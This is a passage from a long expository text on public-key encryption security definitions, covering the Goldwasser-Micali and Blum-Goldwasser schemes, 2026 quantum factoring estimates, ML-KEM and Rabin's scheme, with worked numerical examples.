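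The two messages can be ones that nobody would send. The definition also allows a distinguishable pair to exist, as long as no efficient message-finder can produce it. In the modified scheme from the previous section, which leaves a message unencrypted if it is a prime factor of the modulus, the two factors form such a pair. An eavesdropper can easily tell which one was sent, but finding the pair requires factoring the modulus.

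### Why proofs use this definition

A direct proof of semantic security has to handle an unknown distribution, an unknown and possibly uncomputable function, and a baseline that depends on both. In the two-message game, the baseline is always one half and the adversary's answer is a single bit, which suits a reduction from a yes-or-no problem. For example, if the only messages are 0 and 1, and a scheme encrypts 0 as a quadratic non-residue and 1 as a residue, winning the game means recognising quadratic residues.

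Indistinguishability is also convenient for designers who use encryption inside a larger protocol. They can replace a ciphertext with an encryption of something meaningless and know that no efficient adversary will behave noticeably differently. The simulator in the previous section relies on this when it runs the adversary on a fake ciphertext.

Being unable to tell which of two messages was encrypted is less obviously what users want from encryption than semantic security is. Someone who proves that a scheme has this indistinguishability property still has to show that it hides all partial information about the message.

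### What the 1984 paper proved

Goldwasser and Micali proved that every polynomially secure scheme is semantically secure. They did not prove the converse, so they left open whether semantic security was a weaker requirement.

Andrew Yao had already proposed a third definition, based on information theory. By 1986, researchers had proved several protocols correct using polynomial security. Sloan asked whether those protocols were secure only in that sense or more generally, and how to decide which definition was correct. He thought the best answer would be that all three were equivalent. His thesis supplies the missing proofs, including one he credits to Charles Rackoff, and relies on the 1984 paper for the direction already known. Micali and colleagues published the full journal version in 1988.

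### From semantic security to indistinguishability

A semantically secure scheme must have indistinguishability. To prove this, suppose a scheme lacks indistinguishability, so there are two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$, that an adversary can tell apart with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is not negligible. Consider a distribution that gives each of these messages probability one half and all others probability zero, and let $f(m) = m$. The adversary can guess the message from the ciphertext with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, while nobody can guess it with probability above $1/2$ without the ciphertext. The scheme is therefore not semantically secure.

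The proof depends on changing the distribution of messages while keeping the scheme fixed. This was not always possible under the original definitions.

### The repair of 1986

Goldwasser and Micali gave the key generator a description of the message distribution as an input. Sloan called such schemes "aware" and showed that they can be semantically secure without being polynomially secure.

Any polynomially secure scheme can be modified so that it remains semantically secure but is no longer polynomially secure. The modification affects only one message distribution, the uniform distribution on $n$-bit strings. When the key generator is given that distribution, it produces an encryption algorithm that sends the all-zeros and all-ones strings unencrypted. A message-finder can output those two strings, so the modified scheme is not polynomially secure. But a message drawn from the uniform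 distribution is one of them with probability only $2/2^n$, so an eavesdropper gains almost nothing on average and the scheme is still semantically secure.

The short proof above would assign probability one half to each of the two weak strings. An aware key generator takes a description of this distribution as input and reverts to encrypting both strings properly, so the eavesdropper can no longer tell them apart.

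Sloan's repair was to make the key generator "oblivious", which means that it receives no information about the distribution and its keys must be secure for every distribution. He argued for this change because it makes the two definitions equivalent and because cryptographers in practice already tried to design schemes that would be secure for any messages. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme already met the stronger requirement, although they had claimed only the weaker one.

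### From indistinguishability to semantic security

Dodis and Ruhl gave a short proof of this direction in 1999. (Their introduction describes the opposite direction as the difficult one, but their proofs show that it is this one.) Suppose a predictor $A$ reads ciphertexts and guesses $f(m)$ correctly with probability at least $p + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the baseline, averaged over keys. An adversary can use $A$ to play the game with two messages:

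1. She runs $A$ on the ciphertext and gets a guess $g$.
2. If $g$ equals $f(m_0)$ but not $f(m_1)$, she answers 0.
3. If $g$ equals $f(m_1)$ but not $f(m_0)$, she answers 1.
4. If $g$ equals both or neither, she tosses a coin.

To see how often she wins, draw both messages independently from the distribution on which $A$ succeeds. Her procedure treats the two messages alike, so it is enough to consider a ciphertext of $m_0$. She wins for certain when $g$ matches only $f(m_0)$, and half the time when $g$ matches both values or neither. Adding these up gives

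$$\Pr[\text{win}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(\Pr[g = f(m_0)] - \Pr[g = f(m_1)]\Bigr).$$

The probability that $g = f(m_0)$ is at least $p + \varepsilon$, by assumption. The message $m_1$ had no part in making the ciphertext, so as a guess at $f(m_1)$, $g$ is no better than a guess made without any ciphertext. It is right with probability at most $p$. The adversary therefore wins with probability at least

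$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\bigl((p + \varepsilon) - p\bigr) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This is an average over random pairs of messages, so at least one pair must do as well as the average.

In the referendum where 70% vote "yes", suppose a predictor guesses "yes" for 90% of encrypted "yes" votes and 60% of encrypted "no" votes. It is right $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75\%$ of the time, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the adversary should win at least 52.5% of the time. An independently drawn vote matches the predictor's guess 62.4% of the time, so she actually wins 56.3% of games. She wins 65% of the time when the pair is "yes" and "no", but in 58% of random pairs both votes are the same and she can only toss a coin.

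The last step shows that a good pair exists without finding it. That is enough when the attacker is a circuit, because the circuit can contain the pair, but an ordinary program has to find the pair itself. Some years before Dodis and Ruhl, Goldreich proved in *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge* that suitably adapted versions of the two definitions are equivalent for such programs too.

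Later textbooks often include the independent message in the definition of semantic security itself. Beame (2006), in *Semantic Security vs Indistinguishability Security*, compares how well a predictor guesses $f(M)$ when given an encryption of $M$ and when given an encryption of an unrelated message $M'$ from the same distribution. The proof is then almost immediate, because the adversary can submit $M$ and $M'$ as her two messages and check whether the prediction equals $f(M)$.

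### Functions that nobody can check

In steps 2 and 3 the adversary has to compare $g$ with $f(m_0)$ and $f(m_1)$. She can do this because Dodis and Ruhl restrict $f$ to verifiable functions, whose values an efficient circuit can check but need not be able to compute. If the message is a large number and $f$ gives its prime factors, finding the factors may be infeasible, but checking a proposed list is easy. Whether a program ever stops running is not a verifiable function in this sense.

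A proof for unrestricted functions must avoid evaluating $f$, which it does by considering how often the predictor gives one particular answer. Laur's *A Connection between Indistinguishability and Semantic Security* gives a compact version, which groups the messages by their value of $f$. Let $p_v$ be the probability of the value $v$, and let $v_1$ be the most likely value, so that $p_{v_1}$ is the baseline. Write $r(v \mid w)$ for the probability that the predictor answers $v$ given an encryption of a message whose true value is $w$.

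Whenever the predictor answers $v$ for a message whose true value is $v_1$, it makes a mistake. Since $v_1$ is at least as likely as $v$, these mistakes cost at least $p_v \cdot r(v \mid v_1)$. Correct answers of $v$ contribute $p_v \cdot r(v \mid v)$. So the predictor's advantage $\varepsilon$ over the baseline satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \sum_{v \neq v_1} p_v \bigl(r(v \mid v) - r(v \mid v_1)\bigr).$$

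The weights $p_v$ in this sum add up to at most 1, so for some value $v$ the difference in brackets must be at least $\varepsilon$. Some message with value $v$ and some message with value $v_1$ must then have ciphertexts on which the predictor answers $v$ at rates that differ by at least $\varepsilon$. To tell them apart, the adversary runs the predictor and checks whether its answer is the fixed string $v$, without computing or verifying $f$.

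In the referendum, $v_1$ is "yes" and $v$ is "no". The predictor outputs "no" for 40% of "no" votes and 10% of "yes" votes, a gap of 0.3.

Laur points out that one cannot tell from this argument which value and which messages to use. That doesn't matter if the distribution is fixed in advance, but an adversary who can influence what people encrypt, as armies in wartime often can, has to find the messages during the attack. Laur therefore requires that the messages be efficient to sample and the function efficient to compute.

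In their 1984 proof, Goldwasser and Micali find the messages by trial and error, using only the efficient message generator. Their algorithm fixes one random message and keeps drawing others, comparing the predictor's answers on many encryptions of both, until some answer appears noticeably more often for one message than for the other. They showed that the messages for which this difference in frequency exceeds $\varepsilon/10$ have total probability greater than $\varepsilon/10$, so the search does not take long. Sampling errors reduce the guaranteed difference to $\varepsilon/20$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that guarantees a win only 50.125% of the time, compared with 52.5% in Dodis and Ruhl's proof. Both advantages are non-negligible if $\varepsilon$ is, so the asymptotic theorem is the same.

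### Yao's definition

Yao (1982) proposed an information theory that counts only the information people can extract with a feasible amount of computation. Classical information theory measures how many bits it takes to communicate a message. Yao asked whether having the ciphertexts lets people communicate the plaintexts with fewer bits.

Suppose Alice knows a long series of messages, and Bob wants to learn all of them. Both know the distribution of the messages and can do only a polynomial amount of computation. Let $C(M)$ be the smallest average number of bits per message that Alice can send so that Bob almost always recovers the whole series. Let $C(M \mid E(M))$ be the same minimum when Alice and Bob also have a ciphertext of every message, but not the private key. The scheme is secure in Yao's sense if the two minimums differ by at most a negligible amount for every distribution.

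For a fair yes-or-no vote, $C(M)$ is one bit. Rackoff proved that if an adversary can distinguish the two ciphertexts even slightly better than by guessing, Alice can send fewer bits. Instead of the votes, she sends one bit for each neighbouring pair, 1 if the two votes differ and 0 if they are the same. If the votes are 10110, she sends 1101, which is one bit shorter. Bob then knows that the votes are either 10110 or the opposite, 01001. To choose between them, he runs the distinguisher on the five ciphertexts. If it returns 10010, with one mistake, he picks 10110, because the result agrees with 10110 in four places and with 01001 in only one.

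A weak distinguisher needs a longer series. If the distinguisher is right 60% of the time and there are 1,000 votes, Bob picks the wrong series with probability at most about two in a billion. The saving is then one bit in 1,000. In general, the series has polynomial length, so the saving per message is one divided by a polynomial, which is not negligible.

To prove the converse, Sloan starts with a method that uses the ciphertexts to save bits, and replaces the ciphertexts one at a time with an encryption of a single unrelated message. After the last replacement, the method can no longer both save bits and recover the messages as before. Otherwise one could build the useless ciphertext into the two circuits and get the same saving without sharing any ciphertexts. So at least one replacement must noticeably change either the number of bits Alice sends or how often Bob succeeds. An adversary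 can use that change to tell an encryption of the original message from an encryption of the unrelated one.

That argument needs another repair because Yao had modelled Alice and Bob as Turing machines. A shared random string might help two Turing machines compress messages, and a ciphertext is such a string even if it reveals nothing, so it was possible that no scheme met the definition. Sloan modelled Alice and Bob as circuits, which can have a shared string built in whether or not they receive ciphertexts. He also extended the definition from deterministic secret-key encryption to probabilistic public-key encryption. This definition needs an oblivious key generator too, as the aware scheme with two weak strings had shown, because strings that rare have almost no effect on the average number of bits.

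### Telephone calls and public directories

Sloan also found that the definitions depend on when the sender chooses the message. In what he calls a three-pass system, Bob telephones Alice to say he has a message. Alice generates a new key pair and reads him the public key, and Bob replies with the ciphertext. The message and the key are independent, so a definition can require that the adversary be unable to distinguish any two messages fixed before Alice generates the key.

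In a one-pass system, Bob looks up Alice's public key in a directory, as Diffie and Hellman had proposed. He can read the key before he chooses his message, so the message may depend on it. One can then require security only for messages that are efficiently computable from the key.

A scheme can be secure when messages are chosen before the key is generated, yet insecure when they can depend on the public key. Suppose Alice's public key includes two long random strings, and her encryption algorithm sends either string unencrypted if it is the message. If Bob chose his message before she generated the key, it almost certainly differs from both. But an adversary who has read the public key can choose those two strings as the test messages and tell which one was encrypted.

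The 1984 definition of polynomial security covered messages chosen using the public key, since its message-finder takes the key as input. The message generator in the 1984 definition of semantic security did not. For one-pass systems, Sloan added an adversary that chooses the distribution of messages after seeing the public key. The three definitions are equivalent in each setting, but the one-pass versions are not equivalent to the three-pass versions.

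Neither setting covers the case where the message is the private key itself, because even someone who has read the directory cannot efficiently compute that key. The 1984 definition does not cover this case either.

The proof of security also fails for this message. The reduction is given a modulus without its factors and must produce a realistic ciphertext for the attacker. If that ciphertext has to encrypt the factors, the reduction cannot produce it without them. Sloan thought it conceivable that, for every public-key scheme then known, an encryption of the private key made the private key easy to compute. This was a practical limitation, because protocol designers wanted to send encrypted private keys. Doing so safely would have given a trivial solution to verifiable secret sharing, in which several people receive shares of a secret and can check that the shares are genuine.

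### What the agreement supports

Sloan argued that the equivalence "suggests that one has indeed found a strong, natural definition." The three definitions start from different ideas: guessing a fact about a message, telling two messages apart, and saving bits. If each merely reflected its own wording, the same schemes would probably not satisfy all three. The equivalence also helps designers, who can prove indistinguishability, the easiest of the three, and get the protection of the other two.

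The agreement is weaker evidence that the notion is right than three separate discoveries would be. Goldwasser and Micali wrote two of the definitions in the same paper, and by 1983 they had written a paper on digital signatures with Yao. The definitions also agreed only after Sloan had adjusted them, and he preferred oblivious key generators partly because they made the definitions agree. That reason alone would have made his argument circular. His other reason, that designers already aimed for security with any messages, does not depend on the equivalence.

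The definitions also share assumptions, which proving that they agree does not test. In the telephone setting, the scheme with two random strings in its public key satisfies all three definitions, but it is insecure if Alice puts her key in a directory. All three also assume, in both settings, that the adversary only listens. Goldwasser, Micali and Po Tong had already shown in 1982 that an adversary who is also a user of the system may be able to break it by communicating with other users.

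Beame redefines semantic security and indistinguishability for a stronger adversary, who can have messages of her choice encrypted, and notes that the two definitions also agree when she can have ciphertexts decrypted. Since the definitions agree under both weak and strong attacks, their agreement doesn't help a designer decide which attacks to expect.

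## The first probabilistic encryption schemes and what they cost

In their 1984 paper, Goldwasser and Micali described a scheme that Sako (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Goldwasser-Micali Encryption Scheme*, calls the first to achieve semantic security against a passive adversary. It encrypts each bit separately, which made the security proof possible but also made the ciphertexts much longer than the messages. Later schemes met the same definition with shorter ciphertexts.

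### The Goldwasser-Micali scheme

1. Alice picks two large random primes $p$ and $q$ of the same length and multiplies them to get $n$.
2. She picks a number $y$ that is a non-residue modulo both primes, so its Jacobi symbol modulo $n$ is $+1$. Menezes and colleagues call such a number a pseudosquare.
3. She publishes $n$ and $y$, and keeps $p$ and $q$ secret.
4. For each bit of his message, Bob picks a fresh random number $r$. He sends $r^2$ modulo $n$ if the bit is 0, and $y r^2$ modulo $n$ if it is 1.
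5. Alice tests whether each number she receives is a quadratic residue modulo $p$. If it is, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. (The 1984 paper prints this rule the wrong way round.)

With $n = 77$ and $y = 6$, Alice can run the test modulo 7 by raising the ciphertext to the power 3:

| Bit | $r$ | Ciphertext | Alice's test modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | $4^3 \equiv 1$ |
| 1 | 2 | 24 | $24^3 \equiv -1$ |
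| 1 | 3 | 54 | $54^3 \equiv -1$ |

Testing one prime is enough, because every ciphertext has Jacobi symbol $+1$ and is therefore a residue modulo both primes or neither. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the Jacobi symbol, since it is $+1$ whichever bit was encrypted. Each bit has only 15 possible ciphertexts modulo 77, but more than $2^{2000}$ with a 2048-bit modulus, so at that size she has almost no chance of producing the one Bob sent by trial encryption.

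Bob needs $y$ because he cannot recognize a pseudosquare without the factors. Once he has one, multiplying it by a random square gives him each pseudosquare with equal probability.

### Turning a slight advantage into reliable answers

The security proof has two main steps. The first concerns a program that guesses whether numbers with symbol $+1$ are residues, and is right slightly more often than chance. Suppose it outputs "residue" for 60% of residues and 55% of pseudosquares. It is right 52.5% of the time, but nobody can tell which guesses are right, and running it again on the same number may only produce the same output.

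Goldwasser and Micali's solution was to ask about different numbers with the same status. Multiplying a residue by a random square gives a random residue, and multiplying a pseudosquare by a random square gives a random pseudosquare. For example, multiplying 6 by each of the 15 residues modulo 77 gives each of the 15 pseudosquares exactly once. This leads to a test for any number $z$ with symbol $+1$:

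1. Square 10,000 random numbers and run the program on the results. It answers "residue" about 60% of the time.
2. Multiply $z$ by 10,000 new random squares and run the program on the products. It answers "residue" about 60% of the time if $z$ is a residue, and about 55% if it is not.
3. If the two rates differ by less than 2.5 percentage points, conclude that $z$ is a residue. Otherwise, conclude that it is a pseudosquare.

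This test gives the wrong answer less than once in 1,000 runs, whatever $z$ is. A smaller advantage requires more runs, but their number stays polynomial as long as the advantage is not negligible. For a given modulus, recognizing residues is therefore either hard on average for almost every efficient program or easy for every number. Goldwasser and Micali described it as either "everywhere hard" or "everywhere easy".

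The theorem doesn't carry over from one modulus to another. Some moduli are easy to factor, such as those whose two primes are very close together. The hardness assumption therefore has to hold for all but a small share of the moduli Alice might generate.

Publishing $y$ might also have weakened the scheme, since an eavesdropper normally has no certified pseudosquare. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a randomly chosen $y$ doesn't help her. Suppose an efficient program could recognize residues when given a suitable $y$. Someone without one could try random numbers with symbol $+1$ in its place, testing the program each time on known squares and on random multiples of other numbers. Once the program outputs "residue" for all the squares and "non-residue" for all the multiples of some other number, it can tell the two kinds apart, whether or not the number used in place of $y$ is a pseudosquare.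 This search takes polynomial time, so the program would have made the problem easy without $y$ too.

### Walking from one message to another

The second step deals with an adversary who can tell apart encryptions of two whole messages. Suppose the messages are 1011 and 0110, and she outputs 1 for 62% of encryptions of the first and 38% of encryptions of the second. One can walk from the first message to the second by changing one bit at a time:

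| Message | How often she outputs 1 |
|---|---|
| 1011 | 62% |
| 0011 | 60% |
| 0111 | 41% |
| 0110 | 38% |

The total drop is 24 percentage points over three steps, so at least one step must account for 8 points or more. The largest drop is 19 points, between 0011 and 0111, which differ only in the second bit. Anyone can estimate these rates by encrypting each message many times with the public key and running the adversary on the ciphertexts.

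To test whether a number $z$ is a residue, one encrypts the first, third and fourth bits normally, as 0, 1 and 1, and puts $z$ in the second place. If $z$ is a random residue, the result is an ordinary encryption of 0011, and the adversary outputs 1 with probability 60%. If $z$ is a random pseudosquare, the result is an encryption of 0111, and the probability is 41%. Guessing "residue" when the adversary outputs 1 and "pseudosquare" otherwise is right $(60 + 59)/2 = 59.5\%$ of the time. The first step of the proof turns this into a reliable test for every number, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient test exists.

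Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument because each intermediate message combines parts of the first and last messages. The intermediate messages need not make sense, and the adversary may not have been built to distinguish them. Sloan's proof about Yao's definition uses the same kind of argument, replacing ciphertexts one at a time.

For messages of $l$ bits, the largest step is at least $1/l$ of the total gap. This is one reason the reduction is loose for long messages.

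### 32 kilobytes for a short key

With a 2048-bit modulus, each bit of plaintext becomes a 2,048-bit number. A 128-bit key for a conventional cipher becomes $128 \times 2{,}048 = 262{,}144$ bits, or 32 KiB, and a one-megabyte file becomes about two gigabytes. Goldwasser and Micali used two $k$-bit primes, so the modulus and each ciphertext number have about $2k$ bits, although they wrote that each plaintext bit expands into $k$ bits.

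Encrypting the 128-bit key takes 128 squarings and, on average, 64 multiplications by $y$. Decrypting it takes 128 tests for quadratic residues. Textbook RSA with exponent 3 encrypts the same key with two multiplications but doesn't hide the key properly.

Some expansion is unavoidable. Each plaintext needs many ciphertexts, so there must be more ciphertexts than plaintexts. But the definition does not require the ciphertext to be thousands of times longer than the plaintext.

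### The Blum-Goldwasser scheme

Manuel Blum and Shafi Goldwasser presented a much cheaper scheme at the CRYPTO conference in 1984. Blum and Goldwasser (1985), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, stretch one random number into a long string of unpredictable bits and use the string to mask the message. Menezes and colleagues give a version with slightly simpler conditions on the primes:

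1. Alice publishes $n = pq$, where both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.
2. Bob squares a random number modulo $n$ to get a starting value $x_0$, then keeps squaring to get $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on.
3. He takes the last few binary digits of each new square as a mask for the next few bits of the message. Where the mask has a 1, he flips the message bit, and where it has a 0, he leaves it alone.
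4. He sends the masked message and one further square.

In their example, $n = 499 \times 547 = 272{,}953$ and $x_0 = 399^2 = 159{,}201$. Bob sends a 20-bit message in blocks of four:

| Square | Last four digits | Message block | Masked block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180539 | 1011 | 1001 | 0010 |
| 193932 | 1100 | 1100 | 0000 |
| 245613 | 1101 | 0001 | 1100 |
| 130286 | 1110 | 0000 | 1110 |
| 40632 | 1000 | 1100 | 0100 |

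He sends the five masked blocks and the next square, 139680.

Alice has to work backwards from 139680 to $x_0$ by taking six square roots. Every residue has four square roots modulo $n$, but with primes of this form only one of them is itself a residue, so she knows which root Bob had. A square root modulo $p$ is a power with exponent $(p+1)/4$, so she can take all six roots at once by raising to a single power, whose exponent she can work out in advance. The exponent is 463 for the prime 499 and 337 for the prime 547. The results are 20 and 24, which the Chinese remainder theorem combines into $x_0$ = 159201. She then squares forwards as Bob did and removes the masks.

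For a 128-bit key and a 2048-bit modulus, the ciphertext has $128 + 2{,}048 = 2{,}176$ bits, about 1/120 as many as in the earlier scheme. The one-megabyte file grows by 256 bytes. With a modulus of this size, each squaring masks about ten bits, so Bob can encrypt the key with about 15 squarings.

The scheme also relies on a weaker assumption, that factoring is hard. Anyone who can factor $n$ can recognize quadratic residues, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. The proof again moves step by step, this time from the real message to random bits, and shows that a successful eavesdropper could predict the last digits of a square root. Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich had already shown that anyone who could predict those digits could factor $n$.

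Blum and Goldwasser wrote that their scheme "compares favorably" with RSA in speed and ciphertext length. With a random public exponent, as in the original RSA proposal, RSA encrypts about two thirds of a bit per multiplication and is far slower than their scheme, but with an exponent of 3 it encrypts faster. Blum and Goldwasser knew of that option and objected that sending the same message to three people would then reveal it, but random padding prevents this attack.

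They also claimed that their scheme was at least as fast as RSA for messages shorter than the modulus. Menezes and colleagues find its decryption slightly slower than RSA's for these messages but faster for longer ones, because RSA needs a new exponentiation for every block.

### Hard-core bits

Blum and Goldwasser's scheme works because some bits of a number's square root are as hard to find as the whole root. A hard-core bit of a function $f$ is easy to compute from $x$, but no efficient adversary can guess it from $f(x)$ with more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and Micali objected that a trapdoor function might expose part of its input, and a proof that a bit is hard-core rules this out for that bit.

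Werner Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Claus Schnorr proved in the 1980s that if RSA is hard to invert, the last bit of its input is hard-core. So to send one secret bit, Bob can encrypt a random number $x$ with RSA and use the last bit of $x$ to mask the secret bit. An eavesdropper can still compute the Jacobi symbol of $x$, but that doesn't help her guess the last bit of $x$.

Their proof is specific to RSA and Rabin's squaring function. Yao had shown in 1982 how to construct a suitable yes-or-no question from any one-to-one trapdoor function, but Blum and Goldwasser noted that his construction expanded messages even more than Goldwasser and Micali's. In 1989 Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a simple hard-core bit that works for every one-way function. Bob picks a random string $r$ as long as $x$ and publishes it with $f(x)$. The hard-core bit is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the places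 where $r$ has a 1. For $x = 1011$ and $r = 0110$, the digits of $x$ in those places are 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

The proof is easiest to see for an adversary who always guesses this bit correctly. Flipping the first digit of $r$ changes the answer exactly when the first digit of $x$ is 1, so two questions reveal that digit, and further pairs reveal the rest. If she is right more than 75% of the time, both answers in a random pair are right more than half the time, so repeating the test and taking the majority still works. Goldreich and Levin showed how to recover $x$ from an adversary with any non-negligible advantage.

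Designers also reduced the overhead by using public-key encryption only for the short key of a conventional cipher, so that only the key expanded. Even with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, this would add 32 KiB to the one-megabyte file instead of expanding it to two gigabytes.

### Use in protocols

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme does not seem to have been used to protect commercial traffic. The Blum-Goldwasser scheme has also received little attention in practice, which Menezes and colleagues attribute to its vulnerability to a chosen-ciphertext attack. But quadratic residues became a common tool for designing protocols. Goldwasser and Micali used them for mental poker, and by 1984 other researchers had used them to generate pseudorandom bits, authenticate messages and exchange or disclose single secret bits.

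Much of the later interest came from the way ciphertexts combine. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of 0 if the encrypted bits are equal and of 1 if they differ. For example, 24 and 54 both encrypt 1 modulo 77, and their product is 64 modulo 77, which is $8^2$ and so encrypts 0. Someone without the private key can therefore compute with encrypted bits, but the same property lets an attacker flip an encrypted vote.

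In 1985 Josh Cohen and Michael Fischer used higher powers in place of squares to design an election in which officials could add up encrypted votes. Pascal Paillier's 1999 scheme allows anyone to add large encrypted numbers. Both schemes are limited to addition. In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted data without a fixed limit, which is enough to run any program on it. Gentry's scheme relied on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, rather than on quadratic residues.

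### Quantum estimates in 2026

A quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm would break both schemes by factoring the modulus. An eavesdropper who had stored old ciphertexts could then decrypt them. Estimates for breaking RSA with a 2048-bit modulus also apply to these schemes, because their moduli have the same form.

The estimates have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA modulus would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, most of which would correct errors in the others. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million, mainly through better arithmetic and error correction. He kept the same hardware assumptions, including a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours.

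The 2026 estimates also assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses a more compact form of error correction that needs connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that the machine can move during the computation. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) use superconducting circuits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error extremely rare.

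| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor a 2048-bit modulus |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | 26,000 | 10 to 100 times "a few days" |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

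These numbers are not directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, which may make such machines harder to build with low error rates than larger but simpler ones.

The October estimate assumes that no bit flips occur during the computation, which would require each cat qubit to go about 100 years without one. The best average so far is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the attack would need about 45,000 qubits if a bit flip occurs about once an hour. Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and their estimate has not yet been peer reviewed.

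The number of operations is also still falling. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) reduce the number of the most resource-intensive operations in Gidney's method by 15% to 46%, compared with the best settings of his method for the same number of error-corrected qubits. But the designs are still far beyond existing machines, which had at most a few hundred physical qubits according to the March paper on atomic qubits.

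### ML-KEM: a new assumption

The definition of semantic security still makes sense if "efficient adversary" includes one with a quantum computer, but a scheme that meets it then needs a different hard problem. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published the *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard*, which describes ML-KEM, a method for sending a random key. In *CRYPTREC*, an evaluation of the scheme, Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) say it is designed to keep keys confidential from attackers with large quantum computers.

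ML-KEM relies on a version of the learning with errors problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A small, insecure version of Regev's encryption scheme shows the idea. Alice's secret is $s = 23$, and she works modulo 101. She publishes the pairs (10, 29), (37, 42) and (64, 60). In each pair $(a, b)$, $b$ is $23a$ plus a small error, and the three errors are 1, −1 and 2. Without the errors, anyone could find $s$ by division.

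1. Bob adds up a random selection of the pairs. The first and third give (74, 89).
2. To send 0, he leaves the sum alone. To send 1, he adds 50, about half the modulus, to the second number, which gives (74, 38).
3. Alice subtracts $23 \times 74$ from the second number. For (74, 89) this leaves 3, and for (74, 38) it leaves 53.
4. A result near 0 means 0, and a result near 50 means 1. The remaining 3 is the sum of the two errors.

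A secure version replaces the single secret number 23 with a long list of secret numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient adversary, even one with a quantum computer, can tell Alice's pairs from random ones. It first replaces her public key with random pairs, a change the adversary cannot detect. With enough random pairs, Bob's sum is almost perfectly random, so adding 50 to it reveals nothing. As in 1984, an adversary who could tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 could solve the underlying problem.

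ML-KEM is more efficient because it works with polynomials and encrypts 256 bits together. Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry*, a catalogue of post-quantum schemes, lists a 1,088-byte ciphertext carrying a 32-byte key for the middle of ML-KEM's three security levels. With a 2048-bit modulus, Goldwasser and Micali's scheme would need 64 KiB to encrypt a key of that length, and Blum and Goldwasser's would need 288 bytes.

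The security goal for ML-KEM is still a form of indistinguishability. The adversary sees a ciphertext and a 32-byte string, and must decide whether the string is the key inside the ciphertext or an unrelated random one. She can also have any other ciphertexts decrypted, which Goldwasser and Micali's definition did not allow. MetaMUI's *ML-KEM (FIPS 203)* explains that the designers start with a scheme secure against an eavesdropper and strengthen it with a general method by Eiichiro Fujisaki and Tatsuaki Okamoto. Bob derives his random choices from the message, so that Alice can repeat the encryption after decrypting and reject any ciphertext that doesn't match.

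Replacing the old schemes takes years. Jacobs reported in May 2025, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, that NIST recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030. Nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard, even for ordinary computers, and mathematicians have studied it for a much shorter time than factoring. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend starting the transition immediately and combining old and new methods during it, so that an attacker would have to break both.

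## Rabin's scheme: how a proof of security gives an attacker the factors

The proofs for the Goldwasser-Micali and Blum-Goldwasser schemes assume an attacker who only eavesdrops. Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme was the first public-key scheme with a proof that recovering plaintexts is as hard as factoring, but an attacker who can also get ciphertexts decrypted can use the steps of that proof to find the private key.

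### Squaring modulo n

Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, used the function $x(x+b)$ modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Alice publishes $n$ and $b$. Inverting the function amounts to finding a square root modulo $n$, because if $b = 2d$, adding $d^2$ to the result gives $(x+d)^2$. For example, with $n = 77$, $b = 4$ and $x = 8$, the function gives $8 \times 12 = 96 \equiv 19$, and adding $2^2$ gives 23, which is $10^2$ modulo 77. Later descriptions leave out $b$ and encrypt $m$ as $m^2$ modulo $n$.

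Alice decrypts by taking square roots modulo each prime and combining them. This gives her four candidates, and she has to work out which one Bob sent. Goldwasser and Micali suggested that Bob append a random 20-bit number to his message before squaring it, and send the same 20 bits openly beside the ciphertext. An eavesdropper could have guessed those bits anyway with a chance of about one in a million, so seeing them cannot help her much.

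### Rabin's theorem

Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots modulo $n$ can factor $n$. Suppose someone has a program that takes a quadratic residue and returns one of its square roots. She can factor $n$ as follows:

1. She picks a random number $k$ and computes its square modulo $n$.
2. She gives the square to the program, which returns a root $k_1$.
3. If $k_1$ is $k$ or $n - k$, she starts again with a new $k$.
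4. Otherwise she computes the greatest common divisor (gcd) of $k_1 - k$ and $n$, which is one of the two primes.

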